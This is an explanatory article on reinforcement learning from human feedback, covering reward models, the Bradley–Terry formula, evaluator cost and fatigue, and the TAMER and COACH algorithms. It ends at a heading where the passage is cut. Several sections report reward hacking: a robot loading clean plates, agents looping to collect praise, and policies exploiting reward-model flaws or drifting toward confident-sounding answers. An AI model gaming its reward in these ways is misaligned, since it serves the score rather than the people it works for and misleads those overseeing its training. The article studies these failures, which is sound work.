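# Human evaluators as a source of reward: their limits, and ways to ask them only when needed

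## How human judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. These people are called evaluators, though papers also call them annotators, raters, labellers, trainers or teachers. An evaluator might watch a robot arm reach for a cup, or read two answers from a chatbot, and give a judgement. Software turns the judgement into a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the system to increase it. Evaluators have limited time, they contradict themselves and each other, and sometimes most of them make the same mistake. The reward includes their mistakes as well as their correct judgements, so it matters how judgements are converted into rewards.

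### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. A household robot clearing the table after dinner, for example, is always in some state (three plates and a glass on the table, nothing in the gripper) and chooses an action, such as lifting the glass, which leads to a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number the robot receives after an action, perhaps one point for every dish that reaches the dishwasher unbroken. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole evening, usually with a discount so that a point now counts slightly more than a point later.

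The reward for a single step is a poor guide to whether the step was wise. Fetching a tray earns nothing, but it makes the next ten minutes of work go much faster. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions that take later rewards into account. The value of an action is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The value of a state is the total reward it can expect if it follows its policy from that state. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state. If fetching the tray leads to 9 points on average, and the robot's usual behaviour from that state leads to 7, fetching the tray has an advantage of 2. All three quantities depend on the policy, so fetching a tray may well have a negative advantage if the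 robot's policy leads it to drop half the trays it fetches.

### Why anyone asks a person

A robot that earns one point for each dish it loads could take clean plates out of the cupboard and load those too, and it would outscore one that loaded only the dirty dishes. Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists real cases, including agents that collected intermediate points without ever reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

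An engineer can patch a loophole in a reward formula after seeing it, but for many tasks nobody can write the formula in the first place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is hard to say which function would measure how well the egg is scrambled.

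Instead of judging the system's behaviour, a person could demonstrate the task for the system to imitate. This works when a good demonstrator exists, but it works badly for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that imitators struggle to do better than whoever they imitate. Judging a task takes less skill than performing it. Zhang and colleagues compare the evaluator to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback.

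### Rewarding actions as they happen

The most direct way to use human judgement is to have a person score the robot's actions in place of the scoring formula. For example, after the robot lifts a glass, the evaluator presses a button for good or bad, and the software attaches the press to the state and action the evaluator has just seen. The learning algorithm then updates the policy to make that action more or less likely in that state before the robot moves on to the next item. TAMER treats a press as an estimate of the action's value, while COACH treats it as an estimate of the action's advantage.

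An evaluator who supplies the reward directly has to be there for as long as the system is learning. Christiano and colleagues judged this prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead had people judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a second model to predict how people would judge the rest.

### Comparing outputs and fitting a reward model

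That second model is the reward model. It takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs a prediction of the reward that evaluators would give it. Christiano and colleagues fitted theirs to comparisons, meaning judgements of which of two things is better, because they found that in some domains people compare more easily than they score. Their system, which they tested on simulated robots and Atari video games, ran three processes side by side:

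1. The policy acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to raise the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. Software picked pairs of clips from that behaviour, each one to two seconds long. An evaluator marked one clip as better, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusted to fit every comparison so far. A verdict of "equal" counted as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that the evaluator declined to compare dropped out.

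The updated reward model then went back into the first process, so evaluators kept seeing what the current policy did and could mark down any behaviour that the reward model overrated. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

Language models go through much the same process, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then generate several answers to the same prompt and ask evaluators to choose between them. In one of the survey's examples, from the PRISM dataset, a user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised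 the user to check a recent source, and the evaluator preferred that answer. The choice alone does not show whether the evaluator preferred it for the correct name, the extra length or the cautious tone. A reward model has to infer that from many such pairs. It is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy against the reward model, with a brake. The quantity that the policy maximises on average, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is

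$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the predicted reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones evaluators judged. A policy that strays far from those will tend to find answers that score well for reasons other than quality. Language model developers often work from a fixed batch of comparisons, so there may be no evaluator to notice when this happens.

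Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It raises the probability of the answer evaluators chose relative to the one they rejected, measuring both against the starting model. It relies on the same assumption about how people choose as ordinary reward model training.

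### The Bradley–Terry model

Evaluators supply choices, and a reward model has to output numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of A and B. Equal rewards give 50%. Suppose the gap is 1.39. Then exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, and 1/1.25 is 0.80, so evaluators prefer A 80% of the time. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Christiano and colleagues point to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference in points between two players likewise predicts who will win and how often.

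Fitting uses the formula in reverse, working out the gap from the evaluators' choices. For each comparison, the reward model assigns a probability to the evaluator's choice, and the training penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. With a gap of 1.39, the penalty is 0.22 if the evaluator chose A and 1.61 if they chose B. If evaluators chose A 80 times out of 100, the gap with the smallest total penalty is ln(80/20), or 1.39.

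Only differences between rewards matter here, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues show that for language models, even adding a different amount for each prompt leaves the predicted choices and the best policy unchanged. So if a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 2 to tax advice written for a different prompt, the poem is not necessarily the better answer.

The size of the gap between the rewards for A and B reflects how reliably people choose A over B, not necessarily how strongly they prefer it. If every evaluator slightly prefers A, the data look the same as if A were much better.

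### What the formula takes for granted

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind turning preferences into a reward: preferences are never circular, a single number per output captures them, each comparison depends only on the difference between the two outputs' numbers, comparisons are independent of one another, and who is judging has no effect. Under these assumptions, every choice would reflect a stable preference and errors would be random and independent, but neither is quite true of people.

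People's preferences sometimes form cycles. Someone might prefer answer A to B because A is shorter, B to C because B is more accurate, and C to A because C is friendlier. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons. To fit these preferences, the rewards would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that no reward model that outputs a single number can therefore fit them perfectly.

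A fitted reward can fail to show that evaluators disagree. If half of them always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one, the choices split evenly and the fitted reward gap between the answers is zero, as if nobody cared about length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such hidden groups, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

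The formula predicts almost no mistakes when the gap is large enough, but a bored person can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% and lowers the 80% in the example above to 77%.

The formula is still useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a messier process, worth having because it gives a simple quantity to minimise. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the resulting reward for a measurement. How much harm the approximation does depends heavily on what kind of errors the evaluators make.

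### Random error and bias

Suppose a hundred evaluators compare two answers to a medical question, one correct but hesitant, the other wrong but confident. Ninety choose the correct answer, and ten recognise it but press the wrong button by accident. These mistakes are random errors, which vary from one judgement to the next, so averaging many judgements reduces their effect. The correct answer wins despite them, and more evaluators would make that result more reliable.

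Now suppose that nobody makes a careless mistake, but sixty of a hundred evaluators find the confident, wrong answer more convincing and choose it. This is bias, error that leans the same way across judgements, so averaging doesn't remove it. If ten thousand people were asked, about six thousand would choose the wrong answer. The fitted reward gap would settle at ln(60/40), about 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer, and more data would only make that estimate more precise.

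The Bradley–Terry model allows for evaluators sometimes choosing the worse output through random error, but it has no term for bias. If evaluators share a preference for confident-sounding outputs, the fitted reward will include that preference, and a policy trained on it will drift towards sounding confident.

### Where human judgements enter training today

People no longer supply all of the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three kinds of reward for language models. The first is human feedback. The second is automatic checks, used mostly in mathematics and coding, where software can compare an answer with a known solution. The third is rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge (a model that replaces a human evaluator) scores one at a time. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built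 on preferences apply almost anywhere, but they need preference labels and can be opaque. The paper describes automatic checks as reliable but limited to tasks with an outcome that software can verify, which excludes many of the things people ask chatbots for.

The laboratories' own documents show that they still use human judgements in several ways. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, describes training models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In a longer account the following month, OpenAI explained that one update had added these ratings as an extra reward signal. The company also looks at users' side-by-side preferences when it tests a new model on a small group, but those judgements inform a decision about the model and need not feed into its reward.

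Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training, and Google (2026) still listed it in a training-data summary of July 2026. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that paid workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model mentions preference data in reinforcement learning. This wording doesn't show how much of the data came from people, since AI judges can produce preferences too.

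OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions and data that experienced professionals created, but does not mention human ratings as a reward. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't use them, because the summary follows a form whose questions are about where training data came from, not about rewards.

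## The attention that human feedback demands

A system that learns by trial and error usually needs more trials than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their Atari agents for 50 million steps, at about 15 steps per second of play. Watching one agent's entire training at normal speed would take about 930 hours, or 23 forty-hour weeks.

Judging the steps one by one would take far longer. The contractors in this study took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to answer each query, or request for a judgement. At 4 seconds each, a person can answer 900 queries an hour. Fifty million queries would take 55,600 hours, which is about 28 years of full-time work. Even at the US minimum wage, the labor for one game would cost roughly $400,000.

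### Judging a small sample

Christiano and colleagues instead collected about 5,500 comparisons per Atari game. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps each, so evaluators saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. The reward model then scored every step the agent took. The simulated robots needed only 700 comparisons per task. The experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, depending on the task.

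With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. In the Atari games, most agents improved substantially, but the one playing Qbert never got past the first level when people supplied the judgements. The method also worked where no reward formula existed. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour, although the researchers answered those queries themselves.

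The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the minimum wage, against roughly $25 for the computing. They concluded that there was little left to gain from reducing the number of comparisons. That was reasonable for Atari, where anyone can learn the rules in a few minutes and a judgement takes seconds, but it doesn't apply to work that takes an hour to read or requires an expert to understand.

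Small samples can help with language too. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 blog post from Heidelberg University, describes an experiment in which 800 human ratings of translations were enough to train a useful reward model. Training against it improved a translation system by more than one point of BLEU, a standard measure of how closely translations match reference versions. The system could already translate, so the ratings were needed only to adjust it.

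### How long a judgement takes

Christiano and colleagues found that evaluators needed a while to work out what was happening in even a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips were more useful per clip for training the reward model but less useful per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time had started to grow steadily. They also asked contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

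Clips can also be too short. The researchers suspected this was why training failed on Qbert, where a clip of under two seconds can be confusing. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required significantly more comparisons than clips to achieve the same results.

Text takes longer to judge. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) logged the time of every label that three students gave to tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students only had to choose one of five labels, such as positive or negative, but the median time between labels was about 20 seconds during the practice round. It fell below 9 seconds as they gained experience.

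AI agents that work for hours can leave very long transcripts of commands, results and notes. Suppose a transcript runs to 30,000 words and an evaluator reads 250 words a minute. Reading two such transcripts to make one comparison takes four hours, before the evaluator has checked whether any of the work is correct. That gives the reward model a single choice to learn from, while a contractor could compare 3,600 pairs of Atari clips in the same time. If the evaluator has to be a software engineer who costs $100 an hour, the comparison costs $400, about eleven times the labour bill for a whole Atari agent.

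More detailed feedback could make better use of an expert's time, but it takes longer to give. The Heidelberg post points out that a professional translator will not want to write a correct translation for every output, even though a correction is the most informative feedback available. For some outputs, a quick rating is a more efficient use of the translator's time.

### Matching late feedback to earlier actions

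In real-time training, the evaluator's button press always comes late. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They trained a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would have made 6 to 24 more decisions before the press arrived.

In slow tasks, feedback is easy to match to actions. When people train an agent to play Tetris, each action is the placement of one piece, and any button press while the next piece falls counts towards the previous one. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), which introduced TAMER, reports that several seconds between actions is enough for people to label each one, but several actions per second is too fast. Engineers can slow down a simulation, though this may change the task, but not a real helicopter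 in flight.

For faster tasks, TAMER spreads each press over recent actions according to how likely each is to be the one the evaluator meant. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, a version that uses neural networks and learns from screen images, calculate the weight for an action as

$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt$$

where $t_s$ and $t_e$ are the times at which the action's step starts and ends, $t_f$ is the time of the press, and $f_{\text{delay}}$ is the assumed probability distribution of the delay. Warnell and colleagues treat every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. Suppose the evaluator presses the button at 10 seconds. If an action lasted from 9.0 to 9.5 seconds, the delay would have to be between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds, and the weight is 0.5/3.8, or about 0.13. An action that started at 9.9 seconds gets no weight, because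 nobody reacts that fast. An action that ended before 6 seconds gets none either.

*Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains that the original TAMER divides the reward itself. A one-point press would give the action in this example a label of 0.13, and labels from several presses would add up. Deep TAMER keeps the label at one point but multiplies the resulting correction to the model by 0.13.

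MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, assumes a fixed delay. If the delay is 12 steps of 33 milliseconds, each press counts towards the decision the robot made 0.4 seconds earlier. Earlier decisions also get some credit through an eligibility trace, a running record of past decisions in which older ones gradually fade. If the record fades by 10% per step, a decision ten steps further back gets about 35% as much credit. The trainer can choose how quickly the record fades, for example to praise a whole manoeuvre rather than the last movement in it.

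All these methods give some credit to actions that the evaluator had no opinion about. Much of this misplaced credit should average out over many presses, because the irrelevant actions vary while the one the evaluator liked keeps recurring. It won't average out if two actions always occur together. If a robot always slows down just before it grasps a cup, praise for the grasp will also reward slowing down.

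Comparing recorded clips avoids the problem of reaction time, since evaluators can take as long as they like and they judge each clip as a whole. The reward model then has to infer which moments mattered.

### The cost of being on call

Keeping an evaluator present throughout real-time training is practical if the system learns quickly. Warnell and colleagues used Deep TAMER to train an agent to play Atari Bowling with 15 minutes of human feedback, and it scored higher than people did. They cite earlier agents that trained for days without human feedback and scored between 35 and 70 points out of 270. Part of Deep TAMER's neural network had already learned to compress the game's images before the feedback began. Bowling was the only game they tested, so the result doesn't show that 15 minutes would be enough for a harder one.

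Comparing clips takes less continuous attention, but someone still has to be available while the policy is learning. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. One agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early comparisons didn't cover the situations the agent reached later, so the reward model had learned only part of what mattered.

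They therefore spread the queries over training, with more at the start. On Atari, the query rate fell by half after the first 5 million frames and to about a tenth of its initial level after 45 million. This schedule suits training, but the evaluator would spend more and more of the day waiting. Training took about a day, and paying one person the minimum wage to be available for all 24 hours would cost about $174, nearly five times the $36 for the judgements.

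Contractors booked slots in a spreadsheet. They could start a little early or late, and sometimes had to wait because the server had run out of clips. This kept costs down but made the supply of judgements uneven. One contractor did not follow the usual schedule, and the robot in that experiment improved irregularly. The researchers suspected that uneven labelling also hurt some of the Atari agents, because too many of the judgements covered a narrow range of situations.

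### Why feedback tails off

Evaluators tend to give less feedback as training goes on. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), four groups of people trained TAMER agents, some by key presses alone and some with facial expressions as well. In all four groups, the amount of feedback rose early in training and then "decreased dramatically". The two groups that trained under competitive conditions seemed to give more feedback at first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

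Trainers may give less feedback over time because they tire, but they might also stop praising things that the learner already does reliably. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy "diminishing returns" and count it as a benefit because it reduces the trainer's workload. It also follows from treating feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does. Once a robot fetches the tray every time, fetching it has zero advantage, so there is nothing to praise. An evaluator who judged this way would gradually stop giving feedback without being tired. In a separate experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues found that people do take a learner's past behaviour into account.

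*How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, provides more evidence that trainers often have attention to spare. Students trained agents to play Tetris, and in one version, the agent responded to a drop in feedback by making moves that it predicted the trainer would like less. These trainers gave more feedback overall, so they evidently hadn't reached their limit, though they might still have been somewhat tired. Getting people's attention this way is risky when a bad move can break something, and its effect on how well the agents learned was unclear.

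The mistakes a trainer leaves unpunished might show whether they are satisfied or exhausted, which a count of button presses can't. A satisfied trainer should still react when the learner makes a new mistake, whereas an exhausted one may let it pass. TAMER makes no update when the trainer does nothing because, as Knox and Stone explain, the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left satisfied. This keeps the system from learning the wrong thing from silence, but it also means the system learns nothing from mistakes a tired trainer misses.

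### Whether judgements get worse with time

The quality of people's labels is a better test of fatigue than the quantity. The three students in Abdulmumin and colleagues' study labelled about 3,500 tweets in seven main batches. Agreement between them fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Two of them also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, as people tend to do when they stop thinking about each item.

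Fatigue would explain all of this, but it fits other details less well. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off. If they were tired and rushing, they should also have disagreed more on the tweets they rushed, but they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the ones they agreed about.

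The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students had labelled the same tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute of each other, agreement was 0.98. When they were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The later batches took weeks, partly because they overlapped with coursework deadlines and exam preparation, so the drop may have more to do with interrupted work than with hours spent labelling. Discussion between students may also explain the 0.98, because the software hid each student's labels from the others but couldn't stop students who were working side by side from talking. Even where the students agreed, some of their labels may have been wrong.

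Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, knew of no study that had measured fatigue among people giving feedback to reinforcement learning systems. They cite survey research that found that answers changed severely late in a task and that respondents chose answers to spare themselves further work. They also note that practice could improve an evaluator's judgements while fatigue makes them worse.

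If fatigue reduces the quality of judgements, the order of the queries matters. An evaluator who judges a policy throughout training will be tired by the time the policy becomes skilled. The later judgements are probably harder, since the remaining mistakes are more subtle, and these judgements shape the policy that people will use. Rotating evaluators or mixing some older clips into later sessions would help separate the effects of fatigue from those of a changing policy.

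In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that strain on evaluators can bias their judgements. Most existing language-model data can't be used to check this because, as they point out, the datasets available for analysis usually don't record time on task, breaks or workload. Timestamps are often available, but evaluators' identities may not be, and a researcher needs both to tell whether someone's judgements got worse over an afternoon.

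### What simulated evaluators leave out

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers simulate the evaluator. They choose a task with a known scoring formula, hide the formula from the learning system and write a program that uses it to answer the system's queries. Given two clips from a video game, for example, the program picks the one that earned more points. Unlike a person, it answers immediately and makes no mistakes from fatigue, distraction or misread instructions.

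Researchers can make a simulated evaluator less perfect. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) calls perfect feedback rates unrealistic and also tests its method with one simulated evaluator that gives feedback less often and another whose feedback is less accurate. Poorer feedback slowed learning. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) includes fatigue, which worsens performance by 2% in some experiments and 4% in others. These tests can show whether a method tolerates a given amount of error, but not how much error real fatigue causes, because the researcher has to supply that number.

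Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments with both real and simulated evaluators. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On most of the Atari games, human feedback worked about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and often about as well as simulated feedback with 40% fewer comparisons. The researchers suggested that evaluators' errors, disagreements between contractors and the uneven supply of judgements might explain the weaker results.

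People were sometimes better than the program. In the driving game Enduro, the agent rarely passed another car by chance, so the score gave it little to learn from. Human evaluators tended to reward any progress towards passing one, and their agent outperformed one trained on the score. People also did significantly better than the program at training a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had told them to prefer clips of it standing upright. These comparisons are rough, since each result with real people comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five.

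Simulations also tend to compare methods by the number of judgements each one needs. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues consider this unfair because some queries are harder to answer than others. If one method needs 1,000 judgements at 4 seconds each and another needs 500 at 12 seconds each, the second looks twice as efficient in a simulation, but it would take a person 100 minutes instead of 67.

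## Feedback that changes as the learner changes

A simulated evaluator gives the same action the same score every time, but a person may not. Suppose a household robot usually leaves dirty forks on the table. The first time it drops one in the sink, its owner will probably praise it. A month later, when the robot normally puts forks in the dishwasher, the owner will probably scold it for dropping one in the sink, because they now expect more. Feedback that varies with how well the learner has been behaving is called policy-dependent feedback.

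Animal trainers deliberately change their feedback as the animal learns. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, trainers learn to praise a good action less as the animal adopts it, give stronger feedback for bigger changes, and praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement but punish it later. This is a sensible way to teach in stages, but it causes problems for software that treats every button press as a fixed score.

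### The virtual dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether ordinary people do the same. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog started out "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path.

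After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "Do Nothing" at zero. Each dog made the trip three times. It behaved as described on the first two trips, but on the third trip every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that third trip.

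People who had been watching a bad dog gave this step an average of +9.8, while those with an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those with a good dog −10.8. If feedback depended only on the action, the three averages should have been about the same. Fatigue could explain why praise fades over a session, but not why one group praised the same step that the other two criticized.

The results don't show that people measure improvement precisely. Someone who compared the step with the dog's usual behaviour should have given the alright dog about zero, since it was only repeating itself, and the good dog the lowest score. Instead, the alright dog got the lowest average, although the difference from the good dog wasn't statistically significant. Participants may have lost patience with a dog that kept taking the detour no matter what they did.

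### More praise than blame

People tend to praise more than they blame. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 27 people who trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who trained a simulated car to climb a hill. Of the 46 people, 45 gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts.

Good performance doesn't fully explain this, because evaluators also gave more praise than blame to the eight of 27 Tetris agents (about 30%) that couldn't clear even ten lines a game. Some of that praise may have been for small improvements, but an agent that is still terrible at the end of training can't have improved very much.

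A robot's appearance might make people more generous. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it down in the right place. Each person saw two successes and two failures per robot face. The average ratio of praise to blame was 1.71 for a plain face and 2.65 for a cute one. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Praise outweighed blame for both faces, even though half the attempts failed.

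### Looping to collect praise

Generous feedback is risky if the software treats it as reward to be collected. Suppose an evaluator gives a robot one point for every step towards a door and nothing for a step back. The robot can earn a point every two steps by walking back and forth forever, but if it reaches the door, the session ends and it stops earning points. Knox and Stone call this kind of positive reward cycle a "positive circuit".

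The value of the cycle depends on the discount factor, γ. A point that arrives t steps from now counts as γ to the power t, so if γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. If γ is 1, future rewards count in full, and any loop that earns more praise than blame is worth an infinite amount. No bonus for reaching the goal can exceed that. With γ at 0.99, a loop that earns half a point per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50 points. Walking 20 steps to the door at one point per step is worth less than 20, so the robot should keep looping.

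Knox and Stone tested this with the feedback from the 19 people who had trained the car. They fitted a reward model to each person's feedback and trained new agents on each model with various discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents trained with γ at 1 typically did well for a while and then got much worse. The researchers watched five of these agents, and all five were going in loops. The agents with the worst performance tended to collect the most predicted reward.

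The evaluators had originally trained agents that ignored future rewards, so they might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained agents in a small maze with the discount factor already set. Agents with higher discount factors still reached the goal less often. In 35 of the 42 cases, the person's feedback created at least one loop that earned more praise than blame. Some evaluators seemed to adapt. Only two-thirds gave more praise than blame, and one reported that the robot responded to punishment but hardly to reward.

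Ignoring future rewards removes the incentive to loop, but the evaluator then has to teach the right action in every state. If furniture blocks the usual route to the door, a robot trained this way can't plan another one, because it has learned which steps people like but not that the goal was to reach the door.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tried another remedy by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so that success no longer cut off future praise. Agents that planned ahead could then learn successfully from human reward. But too much praise caused problems again when the software updated nearby states more often than distant ones, which may be unavoidable in tasks too large to update everywhere at once.

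### TAMER

TAMER ignores future rewards. It fits a model, $\hat H(s,a)$, that predicts the feedback a person would give to action $a$ in state $s$. It then chooses the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

TAMER assumes that evaluators already consider later consequences when they score an action, so fetching a tray gets a high score even though it clears no dishes. It also relies on the score for an action staying the same as the learner improves.

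Fading praise can therefore make TAMER unlearn good behaviour. Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points for the best action and 5 for a mediocre one. Once the robot reliably chooses the best action, the evaluator starts giving it only 2 points. The model's prediction for that action falls from 10 towards 2. When it drops below 5, the robot switches to the mediocre action, even though the evaluator has never criticised the best one. Stopping the praise altogether would have done no harm, because TAMER doesn't update its model when the evaluator gives no feedback.

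MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect in their wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. First they showed it the ball and gave many quick rewards for staying still, which added up to a large score. Then they trained it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward, because that one small reward had lowered its prediction for staying still below its prediction for driving.

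Knox and Stone recommend giving recent feedback more weight because they think people's standards change during training. This would reduce the effect of outdated praise for mediocre actions on TAMER, but it would also make faint recent praise lower a good action's score faster.

### COACH

COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

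$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and $V^\pi(s)$ are the values of the action and the state under the current policy, $\pi$. The value of the state is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action.

Suppose there are three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and the learner already behaves well in every other state. The advantages depend on which action it usually chooses:

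| Learner's usual choice | Value of the state | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Each a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action gets praise if the learner starts out behaving badly and blame if it starts out behaving well, much like the "alright" route in the dog experiment.

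After feedback $f$ on an action, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$, is the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and blame moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the fact that common actions get more updates than rare ones.

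For example, suppose a policy has three actions, assigns each a number, and chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. All three numbers start at zero, so each action has a 33% chance. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the best action receives feedback of +5, its number rises by 0.33 and the other two fall by 0.17. The chance of choosing the best action rises to 45%. Zero feedback changes nothing, and even weak praise makes an action more likely, so the policy doesn't unlearn an action when praise for it fades.

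MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage on average. A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better.

On the wheeled robot, COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed at two that combined simpler skills, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. One of the researchers did the training and deliberately used the fading praise that suits COACH, so the result shows that COACH can work with a knowledgeable evaluator but doesn't show that it would work as well with an untrained one.

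*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks but keeps the assumption that feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Zhang and colleagues report that this version was tested in Minecraft and learned from screen images.

### Can evaluators tell what a learner usually does?

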